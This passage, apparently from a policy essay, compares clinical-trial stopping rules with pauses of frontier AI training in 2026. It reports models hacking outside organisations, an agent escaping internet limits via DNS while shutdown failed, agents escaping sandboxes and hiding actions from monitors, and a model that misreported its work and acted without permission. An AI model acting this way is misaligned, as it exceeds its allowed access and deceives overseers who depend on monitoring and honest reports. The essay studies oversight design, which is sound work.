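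By October 1981 z was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23. The board worked through a checklist that one of its members had written, checking whether the two groups had been alike at the start, whether their care had differed since, whether clinics had reported deaths equally well in both, and whether the drug helped in each subgroup. The board found no other explanation for the gap between the groups. Even if propranolol did nothing more in the remaining nine months, the conclusion was very unlikely to change. The consent form also told patients that the study would stop as soon as the drug proved beneficial.

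Some members wanted to continue the trial because patients would take the drug for years and there was little data beyond the third year. They also argued that doctors might distrust a shortened trial, since earlier trials had given mixed results. The board voted by a narrow margin to recommend stopping, and the institute agreed. After an average of 25 months, 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% on placebo.

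The vote was close even though z was well past the boundary. The members mostly agreed that the drug worked but disagreed about whether doctors and patients needed to know more, which cannot be decided by a boundary.

In December 1987 the board of the Physicians' Health Study, which gave aspirin or placebo to 22,071 American doctors, unanimously recommended ending the aspirin part of the study. Too few of the doctors had died of heart and blood vessel disease, the main endpoint, to show whether aspirin affected those deaths. But first heart attacks, a secondary outcome, were 47% less common on aspirin, with a p-value below 0.00001.

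### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Patients who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are about four times as likely to die. In the 1980s doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress these beats and widely expected the drugs to save lives. CAST compared these two drugs and a third, moricizine, with placebo. Only patients whose extra beats had fallen by at least 80% on one of the drugs could enter the main trial.

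CAST was designed to look for benefit. The board asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had planned, and added an advisory boundary for harm. To stay objective, it also decided to read the results in code, as Drug X and Drug Y, though members could break the code whenever they needed to.

In September 1988 the tables showed 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on Drug X and 19 among 571 on Drug Y. The board considered 22 deaths too few to act on, so it remained blinded and planned to meet again in six months. It therefore could not tell whether the gap suggested that the drugs were saving many patients or killing many, although a board normally acts on less evidence of harm than of benefit.

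DeMets and colleagues note that those counts would have crossed the boundary for harm. But the clinics had not yet reported every death. With the late reports added, the count was 10 against 22, which did not cross the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, the evidence for stopping would have weakened within weeks.

The gap soon widened again. Staff at the coordinating centre, who summarised the data every month, alerted the institute in January 1989. The board broke the code in a conference call on 2 March and learned that drug Y was the active treatment. Before acting, it asked staff to confirm which patients had received which drug and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. In mid-April, with both checks complete, there were 33 sudden cardiac deaths on encainide or flecainide and 9 on the matching placebos. The board recommended dropping both drugs. In the final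 count, 63 patients on the drugs had died or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 on placebo.

Few patients had taken moricizine, and its early results were slightly favourable, so the board let that comparison continue in a redesigned trial. The new design gave some patients placebo during the first two weeks, when everyone in the original design had received a drug. By April 1991, 12 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died during their first two weeks. This difference did not cross the boundary, but the board chose to meet again after three months instead of the usual six. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the board recommended stopping.

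### The Women's Health Initiative hormone trial

By the 1990s millions of women were taking hormones after the menopause, many hoping to prevent heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative, a US government programme, gave 16,608 healthy women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. It planned to follow them for an average of about eight and a half years.

The designers expected the hormones to help with some diseases and to cause others, so they set a separate boundary for each. They required less evidence to cross a boundary for harm than one for benefit. They made the boundary for breast cancer easier to cross than the other boundaries for harm because they already suspected that risk. A "global index" counted the first serious event each woman had, such as a heart attack, stroke, cancer, hip fracture or death, to show the overall balance of benefit and harm.

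*Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) describes how the trial was monitored. Late in 1999 the board noticed small but consistent increases in heart and blood vessel problems. No result had crossed a boundary, so the trial continued, but the board directed the investigators to tell participants about the increases, which they did in 2000 and again in 2001.

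At the tenth interim analysis, on 31 May 2002, the z-statistic for breast cancer was 3.19 in the direction of harm, past its boundary of 2.32. The increase in heart disease was still within its boundary, and the global index leaned towards harm with a z of 1.62. The board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were about:

- 7 more cases of coronary heart disease
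- 8 more strokes
- 8 more blood clots in the lungs
- 8 more invasive breast cancers
- 6 fewer colorectal cancers
- 5 fewer hip fractures.

These risks are small, and a committee might have accepted them for a drug that treated a serious illness. But the women were healthy and were taking the hormones largely to stay healthy. Doctors still argue about how far the results apply to women in their early fifties, because the average participant was 63.

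A monitoring committee for a training run would need something like the global index, because the specimen boundary covers one ability at a time. A model slightly below the boundaries for hacking, deceiving its overseers and running unsupervised might be more dangerous than a model slightly over one boundary and far below the others.

### The aducanumab trials

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, tested it in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Each enrolled more than 1,600 people with early disease and compared a low dose, a high dose and placebo over 18 months.

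Biogen planned to run a futility analysis once about half the patients had had time to finish. If conditional power was below 20% for both doses in both trials, the trials could stop. The calculation assumed the drug worked equally well in the two trials, so it used their pooled results to predict how each would end. The trials met this criterion on data collected up to December 2018, and Biogen stopped them in March 2019.

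With the results that had arrived by then included, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a statistically significant difference. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined 2% more than those on placebo. In October 2019 Biogen said it would seek approval after all.

Pooling results across trials can mislead. Suppose two trials are halfway through, with z-statistics of 1.4 and −0.6. If each forecast uses only its own trial's results, the first trial has about a 51% chance of success. If both forecasts use the average of the two effects, the first trial's chance falls to 17% and the second's is close to zero, so the rule stops both.

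Biogen said that a change to the protocol partway through had let more patients reach the full high dose, and that this had helped EMERGE more. If so, the early data came from a weaker treatment than the later data, so forecasting the later results from the early ones was unreliable. Critics replied that Biogen was choosing the successful trial and explaining away the other after seeing both. Because the trials had stopped, nobody could settle the question by finishing them.

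In 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted heavily against the evidence that aducanumab worked. The agency still approved the drug in 2021 because it removed amyloid, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. A futility stop usually does little harm, but stopping the aducanumab trials for futility left the drug's value in dispute for years.

### Do early stops exaggerate?

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it, as the invented heart trial illustrated. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found that a treatment cut the risk of an event by 20%, the stopped trials would typically have reported a cut of about 43%.

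The gap was widest where a trial had stopped with fewer than 500 events, and having a formal stopping rule made no difference to its size. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled completed trials showed no significant benefit. BHAT stopped after roughly 325 deaths. Its designers had expected a 21% reduction in mortality, after allowing for patients who would not keep to their treatment, and it reported 26.5%.

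Several statisticians, including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes, objected in letters to the journal that the comparison was itself biased. Trials that run to the end are the ones whose early results were not inflated by chance, so they underestimate the effect.

To see the size of this bias, suppose many teams run the same trial of an effective drug, with a 90% chance of detecting its effect and one O'Brien–Fleming look at the halfway point. About 31% of the trials stop there, and on average they overstate the effect by about 50%. The other 69% finish and understate it by about 11% on average. An average of all the trials, weighted by size, gives exactly the true effect. Bassler's method would find a large gap between the stopped and finished trials, even though every team followed a sound rule.

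The letters weaken the claim that early stopping distorts the evidence as a whole, but a doctor who reads only the one famous trial that stopped early will still expect too much from the drug. Overestimation matters mainly when a trial stops for benefit, because doctors weigh the size of the benefit against side effects and cost. Chance also inflates the apparent harm when a trial stops for harm, but doctors will avoid the drug whether it raises deaths by 50% or by 100%.

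In a training run, the counterpart of exaggerated benefit is exaggerated safety. In the earlier example, a checkpoint passed if it solved no more than 28 of 200 hacking tasks. A model that could really solve 18% of such tasks would pass about one time in twelve, and its passing scores would average about 13%. A developer who used such a score to plan the next stretch of training would underestimate the model's success rate by about five percentage points. A score that crosses the boundary will also tend to overstate the danger, but a second test during the pause corrects that.

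### Anthropic's threshold and METR's estimate

In 2026 there was a public dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for AI research, a sustained doubling of the pace of that research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time it reached that point. Crossing the threshold was therefore meant to bring stronger safeguards and did not require a halt.

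In May, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

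METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On the same day METR published the results of 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure depends heavily on the method, as the accounts by Lorica, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) make clear:

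| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 |

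METR considers the last figure very weak evidence because it comes from informal polls that employees answered quickly, and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's. It also warns that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

These figures measure the total speed-up from all causes. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. At that share, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, or to about 1.7 using the benchmark figure of 1.9. If the share stayed at 80%, the total would have to reach 2.25 before AI alone had doubled the pace.

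On METR's central figures, Anthropic had roughly reached its threshold only if the threshold counts the total rather than just AI's contribution. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where the company's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, which suggests that only AI's contribution counts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that the company had already crossed the threshold. The meaning of "sustained" is also unclear. METR believes that other causes played a larger role in late 2025, so AI's contribution has been this large for less than a year.

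A committee that had to prove the boundary had been crossed could not have done so in November, because METR's range starts at 1.3. Anthropic could not have proved that it was below the boundary either, because the range extends to 3. Under the rule that requires proof of safety, that uncertainty would count as a crossing.

Anthropic itself decided within days that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In the description of its new model Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models.

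Both statements can be true, and the second is the more cautious judgement because it means acting on a forecast. It also came almost four months after the July models that METR thinks may have crossed the threshold. On the day of METR's report, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, had promised a company analysis of its pace and its position relative to the threshold "in the coming weeks". Investors therefore learned the company's conclusion before the public saw that analysis.

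The public cannot check METR's verdict either. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes the work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable ground for keeping the evidence from the public, and it makes a monitoring committee that could read all of it more important.

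### How the committee votes

Many DMCs try to reach a consensus and vote only if they fail. Disagreement is most awkward when no result has crossed a boundary. The Women's Health Initiative's second trial tested oestrogen alone in women who had had a hysterectomy. The board could not agree whether to stop the trial, and in 2004 the sponsor, the National Institutes of Health, ended it early because of an increase in strokes.

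The specimen charter lets a simple majority decide everything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a different arrangement for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks. A board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or forbid the training of large models. A simple majority could make decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new evaluation method. Consequential decisions, including using a new model inside the project and resuming training after a pause, would need a supermajority.

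The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints, such as the end of pretraining. For the project to continue, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe, and a supermajority would have to accept it. A minority could therefore stop the project, whereas in a DMC that decides by majority, stopping requires a majority.

The effect of the two designs can be calculated for a committee of five. Suppose each member judges correctly 70% of the time whether a model is dangerous, independently of the others:

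| Rule | Dangerous models allowed to continue | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member can stop the run | 0.2% | 83% |
| Four votes needed to continue | 3% | 47% |
| Three votes needed to stop | 16% | 16% |
| Four votes needed to stop | 47% | 3% |

Requiring four votes to continue misses far fewer dangerous models than a simple majority does, but it stops nearly half of the safe ones. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as stopping a safe one, requiring four votes is the better rule only when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 19%. This suggests letting a simple majority recommend a stop at ordinary checks, when danger is unlikely, and requiring four votes to continue after a boundary is crossed, when danger is much more likely.

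In practice the members would read the same reports, so their mistakes would tend to coincide and every rule would miss danger more often than the table suggests. Members can reduce this effect by writing down their views before discussion. A supermajority requirement also gives the developer a reason to appoint people who are easily persuaded, which makes the rules on appointment and dismissal more important.

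### Judgement in both directions

Aducanumab and CAST support letting a committee overrule its boundary. Aducanumab's futility rule relied on an assumption that data from its two trials were contradicting, and a committee free to question that assumption could have asked for a few more months of data. In CAST, a board that acted on the first count would have stopped the trial on incomplete records. Estimates of Anthropic's pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so a boundary tied to any one of them would be partly arbitrary.

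A committee can also use its judgement to explain away a result it does not like. The VIGOR board let its trial continue despite heart problems among patients taking rofecoxib. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly said it was below a threshold that it privately thought it might have crossed. This can happen without anyone lying, because an ambiguous result always has an innocent reading and stopping is expensive.

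Outsiders find it even harder to judge a decision when they cannot see its basis. Anthropic said in late November that it would postpone pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company set the original date, announced the delay and alone will decide when the work is good enough.

A charter can let a committee stop before a boundary is crossed but restrict its freedom to continue afterward. When the committee doubts a result that crosses the boundary, it can help to ask whether it would have raised the same objection to a reassuring result. If testers left the answers where the model could find them, a high score is weak evidence, and the committee should discard it and test again. But if the objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, the low scores from earlier checkpoints were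 just as unreliable, and the committee has lost its evidence that the model was ever safe.

Anyone can point out a flaw in a test before the run. If somebody first notices a flaw on the day the boundary is crossed, it may be real, but the committee should ask for a new test before relying on the objection.

The specimen charter could include these rules in a further annex, which would replace the simple majority after a crossing:

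**Annex D: deciding after a crossing**

1. Checks. Within three working days the evaluation group confirms which checkpoint it tested, looks for faults in the test and collects any results not yet reported. Training waits.
2. Other evidence. The committee also reviews the scores for every other ability, including those just below their lines, together with recent incidents, reports from employees and findings about similar models.
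3. Setting a result aside. The committee may do this only for a fault that would also have invalidated a reassuring result, and only after a repeat test.
4. Votes. Each member writes down a view before the discussion. The committee recommends continuing only if four of its five members agree. At any other time, three members can recommend a pause.
5. Size of the danger. The developer plans its safeguards from the repeat test and not from the score that crossed the line.
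6. Reasons. The committee records why it followed or overruled the boundary, and how each member voted.

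## Carrying out a stop and restarting

A DMC's recommendation protects nobody until the sponsor has told the clinics and the patients have stopped taking the drug.

### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib was a Pfizer drug that raised HDL, often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. Torcetrapib changed cholesterol levels as intended, raising HDL by 72% and lowering LDL, the harmful kind, by 25%.

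By the start of December 2006, 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, against 51 on atorvastatin alone. That gap gives a z-statistic of about 2.7. In the invented heart trial, a z-statistic of that size would have crossed the compromise boundary for harm at any look, but it would have crossed the mirror image of the O'Brien–Fleming boundary only from the third look onwards.

On Saturday 2 December the DMC recommended stopping. That day Pfizer ended all its trials of torcetrapib, on which it had spent about $800 million, and asked doctors to tell patients to stop taking the drug immediately. On 30 November its chief executive had praised the drug to investors as one of the most important of its generation, which suggests the information barrier was working. Pfizer's shares fell by about 11% the following Monday.

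The investigators published the complete results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. With late reports included, 93 patients on torcetrapib and 59 on atorvastatin alone had died. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events were 25% more common on torcetrapib.

Most of a drug's danger ends when patients stop taking it, but halting a training run leaves saved copies of the model that staff can keep using and thieves can steal. A stop therefore has to cover the model's use and storage as well as its training.

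### What stands behind the committee's advice

Pfizer could legally have rejected the recommendation, but it would have had little to gain. US regulations require a sponsor to end the trials within five working days of finding that its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk, and to notify the FDA, the ethics boards and the investigators. An ethics board can also withdraw approval of a trial that has caused unexpected serious harm.

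The FDA can stop a trial itself by imposing a clinical hold. The sponsor may not enrol new patients or give them the drug, and must usually take existing patients off it. To get the hold lifted, the sponsor must respond to each problem the agency has listed. The FDA then has 30 days to reply, and the trial stays stopped until the agency says it can resume.

AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide on 6 September 2020, after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. The UK regulator let the British trial resume within a week. The FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October, although both regulators were assessing the same case. The company was eager to continue in both countries but could not do so on its own judgement.

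Courts and journals also give sponsors reasons to follow a DMC's advice. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over rofecoxib, and documents from the lawsuits revealed the VIGOR board's discussions. Since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that investigators did not register in advance. Under reporting guidelines, authors should also explain any interim analyses and why a trial stopped. A sponsor that overruled its DMC would have to explain the decision to the regulator that decides whether it can sell the drug, to the journals, and perhaps to a jury.

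A committee advising an AI developer would have much weaker support. The pauses of 2026 show what developers did without it.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 July, the day it linked the attack to its agents, OpenAI shut down the service that runs training programs in isolated containers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided for each type of work whether it could resume.

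For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. During that time it strengthened the isolation of its research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring, which had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered some runs that used tools.

The second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

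- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after meeting new safety and security requirements for the training environment. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical. The finding didn't stop the run again, because the requirements concerned safeguards rather than the model's ability. That is a reasonable basis for a restart, since a developer can improve its safeguards but would find it hard to remove a model's hacking ability.

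But OpenAI wrote the requirements after the pause began and decided for itself that it had met them. In its published accounts, it names no outsider who had to approve the restart. The board's Safety and Security Committee received regular briefings on the new controls. Advisers including the security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's account of the break-in, and researchers from METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring during the same weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the release.

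### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured evaluations, some dating back to April. In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted hacking evaluations run by outside parties. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

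An incident triggered this pause too, and the company again decided for itself. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic began only in October. Pausing only certain environments is more precise than halting a whole run and interrupts less training. A trial can do the same by dropping one arm. A limited pause works only if the company knows which environments are dangerous, and Anthropic's models had been breaking into real systems for months before the company noticed.

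### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions through a gap in its filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and then queried a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

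If this was a top-priority alert, OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August should have stopped the run about two hours sooner. The company then paused work on its most capable models, including training and internal use.

OpenAI tested its repairs by having teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environment. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their sandboxes (the sealed environments where they run), moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to message agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed these faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

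OpenAI published this explanation on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its main evidence for restarting was that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. There could still be a route that is difficult to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. An easy route is tolerable only if the shutdown works, and the shutdown had failed in September.

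The day before, METR and Redwood had published the summary of their summer work at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They had not checked OpenAI's patches, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also notes. Their review covered the monitoring system as it stood in July, so it could not show whether the September repairs were good enough.

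### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days after the September pause began, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it described as a separate case from the paused models. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

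Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to a comparison between trial arms, because OpenAI judged the new model against an older one on the same tests. Sam Altman, however, presented the decision as ordinary product judgement. OpenAI plans to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and use it in later versions of GPT-6, in effect going back to an earlier checkpoint.

| Stop | Who decided | Boundary set in advance | Outsiders with access | What allowed a restart |
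|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause, July–August | OpenAI | None for this kind of incident | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood saw parts of the evidence | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest run, held until 28 August | OpenAI | Partly: a written threshold for hacking, without a test score | No outside approval named | New requirements, written during the pause |
| Anthropic's training environments, July–August | Anthropic | None for this kind of incident | METR's employee-level access came later | Anthropic's own decision, after several weeks |
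| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Partly: a 30-minute rule for serious alerts | METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes | Repairs, tested by OpenAI's own agents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's release | OpenAI | Comparison with GPT-6 Astra; no published limit | No outside role named | None; a later model will use the same base |

The lack of an outside check matters more when a company decides to restart a training run than when it decides to stop one, because restarting serves its commercial interest and stopping goes against it.

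### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a standard for such decisions in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, whereas OpenAI would extend them to models not yet deployed.

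A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the details. The document must cover the model's training, the isolation of its environment and the monitoring. It should explain, for example, how staff find and repair tasks that the model can cheat on, and whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team must reply.
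2. Senior leaders review the case, among them the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research. Any one of them can veto the run.
3. During training, the run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time.
4. If a new problem undermines the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company immediately pauses every run it affects.

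The Safety and Security Committee could read the case, and auditors would have enough access to check it. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings. The leader responsible for a run would be held accountable for its safety in performance reviews.

The veto reverses the usual burden, because a run continues only if every reviewer agrees. Three reviewers as accurate and independent as the committee members in the earlier example would all approve a dangerous run only 3% of the time, but at least one would block a safe run 66% of the time. Real reviewers would be less independent, because they work for the same company and feel the same pressure to release models. Giving a fourth veto to an outsider would probably add more protection than giving it to an executive.

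By November, part of the proposal had become routine. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, the system behind OpenAI's 35-second stop. Each research job involving agents must have an approved safety case and an identification number, which the software checks every time the job asks a model for output. Once Control Room has marked a job as stopped, the model no longer responds to it. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to the models. Because the stop doesn't depend on each research team's own code obeying it, this design prevents failures like September's as long as someone or something gives the order.

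A good restart condition should also test for the fault that caused the pause. OpenAI did this for the Hugging Face incident by building traps into its hardest hacking tasks, so that a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would get the same score.

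How much a score of zero shows also depends on the number of attempts. If a model never escapes in n independent attempts, the 97.5% upper confidence limit on its escape rate is about 3.7/n. A developer that runs a million attempts a day and wants to show that the rate is below one in a million would need about 3.7 million attempts without an escape. Tests that use deliberate attacks by strong agents need fewer attempts, because these attacks should succeed more often than accidents do.

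### Pause clauses in safety frameworks

The earliest safety frameworks already included conditions for halting. In an early version of its policy comparison, METR found that all three companies covered would halt development and deployment if their safeguards could not manage the risk. Anthropic's 2023 policy was the clearest example, committing the company to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards.

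Anthropic withdrew that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it might not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The clause had covered a situation Anthropic expected to face, and the company changed the clause as that situation approached. A drug sponsor can also amend a trial's stopping rules, but it must tell the regulator.

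OpenAI still makes a general promise to respond to an unacceptable risk, "including by slowing or stopping our development or deployment", and cites its summer pause as an example. The promise includes no measure of what is unacceptable. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law applies to models it has released. It applies to internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they evade human oversight.

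California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer may rewrite its framework, and even delete a pause clause, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

### What governments can stop

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 laws, standards and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven have binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. The United States has no federal law for stopping AI. State laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose, but they don't grant a power to interrupt a system. An audit under these laws could expose a company that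 had ignored its own monitoring committee, but the training run would continue unless the company chose to halt it.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic disputed the order but trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and the government let it restore access in stages by 1 July.

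The order concerned who could use finished models. It is unpublished, its legal basis is unstated, and it had no criterion set beforehand. But it ended with a restart tied to a specific repair, a step that Perez notes current laws almost entirely neglect. OpenAI agreed under protest to another government request, which delayed the release of GPT-5.6.

The European Union has the most developed powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

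These powers resemble the FDA's control over sales more than its clinical hold. A developer that ignored its monitoring committee would risk having its model kept off a large market. That threat is weaker for a model meant only for internal use, and keeping a model off the market would come too late to prevent damage during training.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a regulator that would act earlier, adapting the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new types of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before starting any run planned to use more than a set amount of compute. It would submit a timeline, estimates of how the model's abilities would progress, and proof that agreed security measures were in place. The regulator would monitor the training and could pause it. During training, the regulator and developer would agree on the requirements the model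 must meet before release and the experiments that would show it meets them.

The estimates would make the power to pause much more useful. The regulator could compare each checkpoint with the developer's own forecast, as the CUSUM in the earlier example does, and intervene when the model improved faster than expected. The proposal concedes that developers might use models internally without permission, that reliable tests do not yet exist for every requirement, and that a compute threshold may cover harmless models. The threshold could also miss models that gain most of their dangerous abilities in post-training.

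According to the proposal, US drug regulation gained its main powers after disasters. In 1937 more than 100 people died from a liquid medicine that its maker had tested only for taste, smell and appearance. The following year, Congress passed a law requiring evidence of safety before a drug went on sale.

Contracts could come sooner than such a regulator. A developer could sign its monitoring committee's charter with a cloud provider, insurer or major customer, and deposit money that it would lose if it trained past a recommended stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract among developers that would go further by letting an independent supervisor block a new run. However, a company that expects to earn more than the penalty by continuing will pay it. A court dispute over whether a boundary was crossed could also outlast the run, so the contract would need to require that training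 stay paused during a dispute.

### The competition objection

Developers' main argument against binding stops is that a company that halts alone gives its rivals the lead. If those rivals are less careful, they may build the same dangerous model with fewer precautions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that this pressure is real. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, she describes the leading companies as locked in a race in which each wants to act responsibly but has a competitor close behind.

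Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued on both sides of this question. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable. If one company held back, he wrote, others would build the technology almost as fast, and if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian states would continue. He favoured denying those states advanced chips to give the democracies time to be more careful.

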